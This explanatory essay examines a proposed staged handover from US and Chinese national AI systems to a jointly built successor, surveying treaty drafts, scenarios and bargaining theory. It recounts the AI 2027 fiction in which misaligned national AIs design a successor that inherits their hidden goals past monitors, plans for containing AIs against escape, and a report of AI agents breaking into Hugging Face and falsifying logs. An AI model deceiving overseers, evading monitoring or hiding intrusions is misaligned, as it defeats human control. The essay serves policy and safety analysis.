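# Staged handover from national AI systems to a jointly built successor

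## What would a handover from national AI systems to a joint one involve?

A staged handover is a proposed arrangement, which no state has tried, in which rival powers give up their separate advanced AI systems in steps while one shared system takes over the work. The rivals design and build this shared system, called the joint successor, together. In the published versions, the rivals are the United States and China.

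Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied a related mathematical problem in which two players with different beliefs and goals build one machine to act for both. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would serve one player better without serving the other worse. He found that such a machine must shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes, rather than keep a fixed split between the two.

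The closest published description of the process is in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, the United States and China build up AI-designed weapons until 2029, then agree to replace both national AIs with a successor whose software and hardware the two AIs design together. International monitors watch the replacement. The deal is a fraud because both AIs are misaligned (they pursue goals their makers did not intend) and the successor inherits those goals. The scenario illustrates how a handover might work but is not evidence that one would. *AI 2027* calls the design step impossible today, and easy only once researchers can reliably align an AI far more capable than people to a written specification.

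### What there is to hand over

The systems at issue are built around frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers make them by deep learning, feeding a network of simple connected units a very large quantity of text, images and other data while a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

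The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the data, specialised labour and large-scale computing needed to develop a leading AI system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the data is already public, according to the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). That leaves three things a state could hand over or withhold: model weights, compute, and skilled people with their methods.

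An AI model's weights are a file, and Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that anyone who holds a model can copy it for free, and that one country's use of it takes nothing away from another's. A state can therefore easily share its weights with a rival, but it still has them afterward. To give them up, it must delete every copy, including any that inspectors don't know about. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, cannot be given up at all, because nobody can recall them after release.

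Compute means the specialised chips, and the calculations done on them, that developers need to train and run AI models. Handing over chips is a physical transfer. Inspectors can count them, and a lorry can carry them to another site, leaving the former owner without them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that chips suit this treatment because large numbers of them are hard to hide, advanced training needs many, and only a few firms make them. It also warns that chips may sit inside sensitive military facilities, and that a country that learns to make its own would escape controls that depend on the present supply chain.

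A state can send its researchers to work on the joint successor, but it cannot make them forget what they know, and those who go home take what they learned with them. This knowledge matters because a better method produces a more capable model from the same chips. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, came from researchers who used about as much data and computing as their predecessors, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of this knowledge does not belong to the two leading powers, the United States and China. According to the *Blueprint*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries.

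A national AI system is the advanced models, computing hardware and staff that a state controls or could command, including those of its private companies. As of 2024 private industry held most AI compute, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts the state's small role in AI with its part in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. An agreement that covered only government-owned models would therefore miss most of what a rival fears.

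"Could command" is the right test because governments have ways to take charge in a crisis. The US president, for example, can use the Defense Production Act to direct private industry. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a second fictional scenario, the president uses the act to sell most of one AI company's compute to a competitor. There is already some official interest in such control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI.

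### The four transfers

Tasks, compute, weights and authority all have to move, and they can move at different times.

A task moves when the successor does the work and people rely on the result. The most important tasks are those a government would fear to see fail or fall under foreign influence, such as running the software that balances a power grid, sifting intelligence reports or planning the use of weapons. Compute moves when chips stop running a national model and start running the successor, so negotiators could express progress as the percentage of compute moved.

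The parties place the successor's weights where neither controls them alone, and they delete or lock away the weights of their national models. Without the second step, each side would still have a complete model of its own to use instead of the successor.

Authority over an AI system is the power to set its instructions, retrain it or switch it off. In a national system, that power belongs to a company's staff or a government's officials. After a handover, it would belong to a joint body, or the successor would follow the treaty and refuse orders that break it. This is the hardest transfer to observe, because inspectors can count chips without learning who instructs the software on them. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of AI agents that keep to treaties, lists the intrusiveness of monitoring how states direct their agents as one obstacle to AI agreements.

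The two sides also need to agree on whether humans can shut down or change their AIs. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an online essay, argues that an AI that lets humans do this probably could not merge with one that does not.

A hypothetical case shows how the parts of a handover can be separated. Suppose Country A uses a national AI system to defend the networks of its ministries and hospitals. The model runs on 10,000 chips under the authority of A's cyber agency. It searches software for flaws, repairs them before attackers can exploit them, and disconnects machines that behave oddly. Existing systems can do part of this. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

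In the first months, the successor only monitors traffic from a few unimportant networks and suggests repairs, which A's engineers compare with the national model's suggestions. It then begins to make the repairs itself, first on those networks and later on the hospitals', while A moves 2,000 chips to it, then 6,000. By this point most of the task and more than half of the compute have moved, but A has given up very little control. Its agency can still order the successor off the networks and restart the old model the same afternoon, because the weights are on a disk in the next building.

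The serious steps come afterwards. Once A deletes the old weights, or puts them where it cannot reach them alone, going back means months of retraining or an open breach of the agreement. Once authority moves to a joint body, A's agency has to ask that body for changes it used to make itself.

A's rival, country B, has different worries about the same sequence. A model that finds flaws in A's software can also find them in B's, so B cares more about whether A's old model is really gone than about who guards A's hospitals. The successor adds another problem, because it will have a list of the weak points in both countries' networks and must repair each country's without revealing them to the other. If B could extract the list of A's weak points, A would have been safer with its old system.

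### How a handover differs from a cap, a pause and a joint laboratory

Other proposals for limiting or sharing AI can look superficially similar to a staged handover. One way to tell them apart is to ask which model guards A's hospitals once the arrangement is fully in force, and who can order that model to stop.

Under a cap on training compute, each country keeps control of its own AI model, which can continue to improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an upper limit on the computing power used to train an AI, which the signatories raise in steps as they meet agreed conditions. He stresses that progress would continue even if the limit were below current practice, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

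A pause stops the development of more capable models but leaves the existing ones running in national hands. It can serve as the first stage of a handover, as it does in the AI Futures Project scenario involving the Defense Production Act. In that scenario, the parties shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. They then spend most of a year making chips that will run only the successor. The economic damage is severe, which is one reason to look for a smoother sequence. A slowdown is milder than a pause. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay AI far beyond human ability until 2040. It is one of several published plans that set out an order of steps.

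The joint laboratory comes closest to a handover. Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek) to build the best model in the world. The laboratory would make one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and each country would get roughly half the chips for running them. A's hospitals might then depend on a model that B's engineers helped to build, but they would use A's version on A's chips, and only A could switch it off. The laboratory would equalise the national systems without replacing them. Other joint projects exclude the rival entirely, such as the American-led partnership of allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

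Only in a handover do the national systems go away and the power to give orders pass to something shared.

### Why anyone would want one

A handover is attractive because it would end the race, and with it the fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country which sees itself falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack while it still can. They reject disarmament as a remedy because a state that gives up AI, unlike one that gives up missiles, also gives up the medicine, science and wealth it could bring. A handover would keep most of those benefits and remove the separate systems that each side fears.

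The case for going further than a joint laboratory depends on how much one worries about secret projects. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that either country could build a better model in private and share an inferior one. They answer that the joint laboratory must stay the best in the world, but this works only as long as it does stay the best. A handover would also take away the chips that a secret project needs, but it would require a far greater sacrifice because each state would lose the ability to act alone.

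*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, argues that powerful AI could provide what rival states have always lacked, an enforcer strong enough to hold them all to a bargain. It concedes that such a settlement would serve whoever holds power when the parties make it, and could lock in any bad goals they have. Even if two governments both wanted the settlement, neither would want to give up its own system first.

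Any schedule for dismantling the national systems assumes three things. First, each side must be able to check well enough that the other has dismantled its system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, though those that rely on hardware will probably remain open to evasion until research advances. Second, both sides must be able to trust how the engineers trained the shared model. This is difficult because nobody can give a model a particular goal by editing its weights, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes, and because a participant could sabotage the training without leaving an obvious trace. Third, there must be a remedy if the successor turns out to be misaligned, since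 by then the national systems that might have restrained it could be gone.

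## Which AI plans already set out an order of steps?

Several published plans would have the United States and China limit, share or merge their most advanced AI. They range from a halt that leaves today's models in national hands to a complete replacement of both countries' systems, though the plan that goes that far is a work of fiction.

### A halt in six stages

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The paper argues that developers are not on track to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It includes a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely, which it says could take decades.

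The treaty would limit training by counting FLOP, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The authors estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so the limit is below what was used to train some models already in use, though existing models could keep running. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The parties would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, because better algorithms could make up for the missing compute.

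An appendix describes six stages from today's situation to the treaty and beyond. In the first, the two heads of state jointly promise to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Each country also starts to track chips and declares a limited amount of what it finds.

In stage two, senior officials on both sides get secure lines to each other. Once a year each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems to the other, including their purpose, abilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not their weights or algorithms. Each also gives notice before very large training runs. In stage three, negotiators work out the limits while the two countries test ways to check each other's chip use. In stage four, the whole treaty takes effect. In stage five, the world works on alignment,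 misuse and the economic and political shocks that superintelligence would bring, and in stage six it builds superintelligence.

A government that reaches the end of stage three has revealed a good deal about its data centres but still has all its chips and models. Nearly all the sacrifice comes in stage four, when both countries accept the training ban, move their chips to monitored sites and stop the forbidden research. The appendix gives no dates and no test that the parties must pass before moving to the next stage. It is presented as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

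The treaty is more exact about what happens when something goes wrong. A country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the case goes to an executive council, which can order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but in that time it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

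The council's first members are the United States and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other. So that a deadlock doesn't prevent action, the draft lets any party with credible evidence take Protective Actions, including force, on its own as a last resort. The council reviews these actions afterwards.

This plan includes no handover. Countries keep their national models, and the sixth stage is a single line that doesn't specify who builds or commands the superintelligence. But a handover could begin at that stage, and it would be easier to arrange then than now because inspectors would already know where most of the chips were.

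### A joint laboratory with no schedule

Goldstein and Salib published a proposal for a joint American and Chinese laboratory in April 2025. Both governments would direct their AI investment into the laboratory until it had the largest stock of compute in the world. Researchers from the two countries would work side by side. Leaks, which companies try to prevent, would help here because the aim is for both countries to advance together.

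Goldstein and Salib want the chips split roughly equally because a shared model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

The proposal describes the laboratory's features but does not put them in order, though the order would matter a great deal. If the two companies merge first, each country's methods pass to the other on the first day, and nobody can take them back. If the governments divide the chips first, the country with more of them gives up its lead before a shared model exists. The proposal also has no condition that would stop the merger or undo it.

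### Slowing down together

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed of the plans. The AI Futures Project released it on 9 July 2026, according to a summary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

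The story starts in the late 2020s, when alarming AI advances convince the American government that it cannot slow its own companies while China keeps going. The president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

The two governments first order the few firms that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check that they comply. They find the chips already in use from sales records and from the size and power consumption of the big data centres, though the project expects them to miss a small share. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

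The two sides build stronger AI only after that. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better models under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. People everywhere can use the results. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when it reaches roughly the level of the most gifted humans. The AIs work inside data centres designed to prevent their escape, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them. One of their main tasks is to solve the alignment problem.

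Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments would give them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. A president or a Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them.

This last step resembles the transfer of authority in a handover, except that no joint successor receives it. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs the values it prefers, or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle their conflicts by bargaining.

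Plan A also tries to keep the American and Chinese economies level. If AI let the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, America's would be about nine times larger than China's after ten years, and America could overpower China without breaking any rule about chips. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. A handover schedule based only on chips and models would not account for this imbalance.

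The pace is a compromise. Going too fast risks misaligned AI and social upheaval. Going too slowly gives the agreement time to collapse, and Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It also gives a hidden project time to catch up, and chips and algorithms time to improve until somebody can train a dangerous model on modest equipment. He concludes the parties need to finish within a decade or two.

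The project also sketches four alternatives, which TIMEWELL summarises as sabotaging China (Plan B), using some of the American lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's authors conceded that Plan S might be better. An employee of Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped produce the scenario, suggested another variant there: heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. He thought this could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

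### Replacing both systems

Only *AI 2027* describes a full replacement, in the ending where the United States and China adopt a shared AI called Consensus-1. The arms race comes first, followed by the agreement, the design work by the two national AIs, and the replacement of both systems.

The order of steps in *AI 2027* explains much of what goes wrong. The governments leave the design of Consensus-1 to AIs that are already misaligned, whereas Plan A puts years of alignment research before any AI gets authority over weapons. The monitors can confirm that each country has switched to Consensus-1, but they can't learn its goals this way.

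The episode is fiction, but any real handover that relied on the national systems for the design work would have the same weakness. Each government would be trusting its own AI to represent it in a negotiation too technical for its officials to follow.

| Plan | Who moves first | How large each step is | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Both countries together, with a joint declaration | Six undated stages, with most of the cost in the fourth | Council rulings, Protective Actions, or withdrawal with 12 months' notice |
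| Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory | Not specified | Not specified, except for a roughly equal split of the chips that run the models | Not specified |
| The AI Futures Project's Plan A | The United States proposes, then both act together | Equal rises in a shared capability ceiling | A planned pause near top human level, bargaining between leaders, and the threat to destroy each other's compute |
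| Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* | Both countries together | Replacement of both national AIs | Nothing stops it in the story |

Every plan either has both countries give something up at the same time or leaves the order unspecified.

### Who settles a disagreement?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an online essay, makes the sharpest criticism of Plan A, which is that it has no procedure for making decisions. The essay uses an example from the plan. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while it works. The economic value would be huge, but safety tests done before a model's release would not cover what it learned afterwards.

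Chinese regulators think the research is fine and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Under Plan A's general rule, a practice is banned everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree it is unsafe.

The essay objects that governments sign agreements to escape this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, is supposed to produce different results than a contest of power would. Under Plan A, each country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts the loss of its own, and the essay sees no step between a shouting match and that destruction. It calls the result a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because two members have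 no tiebreaker, and if other countries get a vote, neither Washington nor Beijing will want to be outvoted.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. He argued that open research and the mutual threat to compute are already better than no agreement.

That defence is fair for Plan A but would be weaker for a handover. If two governments disagree about a line of research, both can ban it while they argue. But if they have already moved half their compute to a joint successor when they disagree about whether it is safe, going back may favour one side and carrying on the other, and there may be no neutral position in which to wait. MIRI's draft at least has deadlines and a council, though a council of two could also deadlock.

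### The case against a deal

China may not want such an agreement. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the critic puts the American lead in AI models at only about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. He notes that China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. A confident country might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a danger it doubts. The project's member replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want the deal, because the side that is falling behind benefits most from a tie.

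A second worry is the power a deal would give the governments running it. Plan A lets governments monitor most AI use, and it predicts that nearly all business and politics will run on AI by then. The plan includes privacy rules for consumers, but the critic points out that the two governments could drop these rules and keep the rest of the agreement. Another commenter argued that any plan for managing AI without concentrating power has a similar version that does concentrate it, and that the governments in charge would have every reason to choose that version.

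The best-known alternative to a deal is deterrence, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state expects this, none tries. The three think the great powers are already in this situation.

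If they are right, a handover would demand great sacrifices for protection that rivals already have. The handover is meant to stop one side from suddenly pulling ahead, and under their scheme neither side can, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. Neither country needs to trust the other, let inspectors in, or work out how to align a shared machine. Each keeps its own AI, with its medicine and its profits, so the question of who disarms first doesn't arise. Both countries also avoid depending on a single successor, whose flaws would affect them at the same time.

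The weak point is the lack of a clear warning that an AI project is nearing a dangerous level. The critic of Plan A contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where radar can detect missiles after launch and each side knows that the other can detect them. He asks readers to imagine that the only evidence of a nuclear launch was a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one might have happened. He was criticising Plan A's threat to destroy compute, but the argument applies equally to sabotage without a treaty. A government could strike too late or over a false alarm. It could also use AI as an excuse to cripple a rival whose economy depends more on chips than its own does.

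There is also a danger of war. Goldstein and Salib write that it is hotly contested whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war. The Iranian nuclear programme offers some evidence of how well sabotage works. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, yet in June 2025 Israel and then the United States still judged it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites. Sabotage probably delayed the programme but did not end it, and Iran could not retaliate in the way that China or the United States could.

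Deterrence also does little about misalignment, because it discourages a country from getting far ahead. If two countries advance at the same speed towards a system that neither can control, neither has made a bid for dominance, so the threat of sabotage may never apply.

These replies still depend on deterrence. MIRI's draft and Plan A both ultimately rely on the threat that one side will destroy the other's hardware. They add agreement about which activities would justify an attack, and inspections that make a mistake less likely. MIRI's draft treaty spells out the threat for this reason, although similar agreements often leave it unstated. A handover would need the same threat in its early stages, while both countries still have national systems. Later the threat would be weaker, because a country that had given up its AI might no longer be able to carry it out.

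### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy is still far from any of these plans. American and Chinese trade negotiators had discussed AI by 21 September 2026, when China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. After Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

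The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The White House promised a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

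An incident channel needs a definition of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

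Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that the current relationship allows.

In November, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American aims for AI talks with China. He wanted the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,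 a Washington research institute, who called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

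The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese version was broader. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had asked the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

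The understanding on military decisions and the incident channel make a start on the first two of MIRI's six stages. The understanding resembles part of the opening declaration, and the channel resembles the secure lines of stage two. The MIRI draft also includes yearly disclosures about each side's most important AI systems in that stage, which would require considerably more trust than a hotline does.

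The principle of human control could also hinder a later handover. Plan A gives an AI the power to refuse a nuclear launch, and a joint successor might need similar power to enforce the agreement that created it. Two governments that had promised to keep humans in every military decision would first have to revise that promise.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

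## Why does neither side want to give up its systems first?

Two governments could understand each other's intentions perfectly, both expect to benefit from a handover, and still fail to agree on one because one of them would later gain by breaking the agreement and nobody could enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Promises without a sheriff

War is costly, so in principle there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states can still fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

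He illustrates the second reason with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. A truce would suit them both, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the other's promise.

The usual way to deter cheating is to keep dealing with the same partner, so that the victim can punish a cheater later. This doesn't work between gunslingers, because a dead victim can't retaliate. It may not work in a handover either, since a country that has deleted its own AI may have little left to retaliate with.

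In a handover, the side that dismantles its systems faster could lose out even without being attacked, because its partner might later demand a larger say in the joint successor. Fearon argues that a declining state often fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both countries had wanted to avoid.

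Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. Bargaining breaks down when the shift from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In a simple version, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize the states are fighting over, and one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the other state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state will tolerate a rise in its rival's chances from 40% to 60%, but not from 40% to 70%.

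The size of each step therefore matters. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If small concessions shift power only slightly, the states never fight, because one asks for a little at a time and the other always finds conceding at least as good as fighting. This is encouraging for a gradual handover, though the peace in the model is hardly fair, since one side keeps losing land.

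### What happens when fighters must disarm

Civil wars are a closer parallel than wars between states, because peace usually requires both sides to give up their separate armies and join one country. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) reports that between 1940 and 1990 negotiators settled 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars.

The two sides in a civil war can often agree on peace terms, but they can't promise to keep them, because each would have to lay down its weapons before there was a police force or government it could trust. Walter used 41 civil wars to test explanations for why such wars are hard to settle, including the common one that the enemies hate each other too much or want things they cannot divide. Seventeen of the wars had serious peace talks, and in 94% of those the two sides drafted at least a ceasefire.

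In six of the seventeen wars, an outside power promised to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty. All six settlements lasted at least five years, which was Walter's test of success. Only two of the other eleven wars had settlements that lasted that long, Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970. In both countries, leaders could pay for fighters' loyalty, so they could hire a fairly neutral force and had no partisan armies to disband.

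Six cases is a small sample, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee the settlements that were most likely to hold anyway. Walter also concedes that a guarantee backed by a very large army is hard to tell apart from a peace the outsider imposed. Still, the pattern fits her explanation better than the idea that the quarrels were beyond compromise.

Walter doubts that the fighters could disarm a step at a time. Gradual disarmament can delay the dangerous moment, but at some point each group becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. Both sides expect this, so they either refuse to start or quit at the first sign of cheating. She adds that even a plan that is 95% safe may look too risky to people who would die if it failed.

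The United States and China would keep their armies and nuclear weapons during a handover, so neither would be as exposed as a disarmed rebel group. But they would have no guarantor, because no third country could punish whichever of them broke the agreement. The guarantors Walter describes had enough force to do that, as Ethiopia did in Sudan and Britain did in Zimbabwe.

### Baruch and Gromyko in 1946

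In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it argued with the Soviet Union about who should go first. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the raw materials.

Under Baruch's plan, bomb production would stop and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs only after the authority was working and the treaty had set punishments for cheating. No great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it".

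Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, reversed the order. On 19 June he presented a treaty that the United Nations catalogued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Its signatories would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Gromyko also argued that no one country could keep the secret of atomic energy to itself for long. Two American government advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

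Each plan put most of the early risk on the other country. Under Baruch's plan, one of the authority's first tasks was to find out how much uranium and thorium the world had and where. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, objected in *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) that the Soviet ban came without simultaneous inspection, and without sanctions unless the Security Council approved them. Another report, *Atomic Energy Control*, records that Gromyko replied to such criticism in August, saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

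The American offer was also less firm than it sounded. The U.S. Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) describe a private discussion between Baruch's team and senior officers on 22 August. Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, though the public seemed to think it had. General Groves thought the stages would take at least five years. General Kenney suggested having the Military Staff Committee, which reported to the Security Council, check whether each stage was complete, partly because this would retain the veto. Baruch had opposed a veto over punishing violators, but at least some of his colleagues liked having one over the timing of American disarmament.

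Participants in the same meeting also discussed compromises. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's associates, suggested that the United States might first hold the bombs in trust, then transfer them to a United Nations force, with their destruction coming only later. A general raised the idea of dividing the components among several countries so that none could use a bomb alone. Others objected that a great power could veto reassembly, and that disassembled bombs could not be used immediately against a violator.

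The order of the steps was probably not the only obstacle. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Department of Energy's *International Control* recounts that the Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb while the United States expanded its arsenal. Still, the dispute shows that two governments can both propose to abolish a weapon yet disagree about the steps for doing so.

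### An exchange in slices

If neither side will go first, they can move together in small steps. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how small those steps need to be.

Suppose countries A and B each hold 100 units of national AI capability. Giving up a unit makes its owner worse off by 1 and the other country better off by 1.5, because the other country has less to fear. If both give up a unit, each gains 0.5. They hand over a slice of their capability at the same time, and each sees immediately whether the other has done so. A country that cheats keeps its own slice and still benefits from the other's, but all cooperation then ends.

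Let *R* be the number of units each country still holds, and *s* the size of the next slice. Let *C* be what each country expects to gain from the relationship after the exchange, for example through trade. A country that cheats loses *C*.

- A country that stays honest to the end gains 0.5 on each of its remaining units and keeps the relationship, so it gets 0.5*R* + *C*.
- A country that cheats now gets 1.5*s* from the other's slice, and nothing after that.

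Honesty pays if 1.5*s* is no more than 0.5*R* + *C*. Dividing both sides by 1.5 gives the limit on the slice:

*s* ≤ *R*/3 + 2*C*/3

With no continuing relationship (*C* = 0), each slice can be at most a third of what is left. The first is 33 units, the second 22 and the third 15. After ten steps each country still has nearly 2 units, and further steps never bring that to zero.

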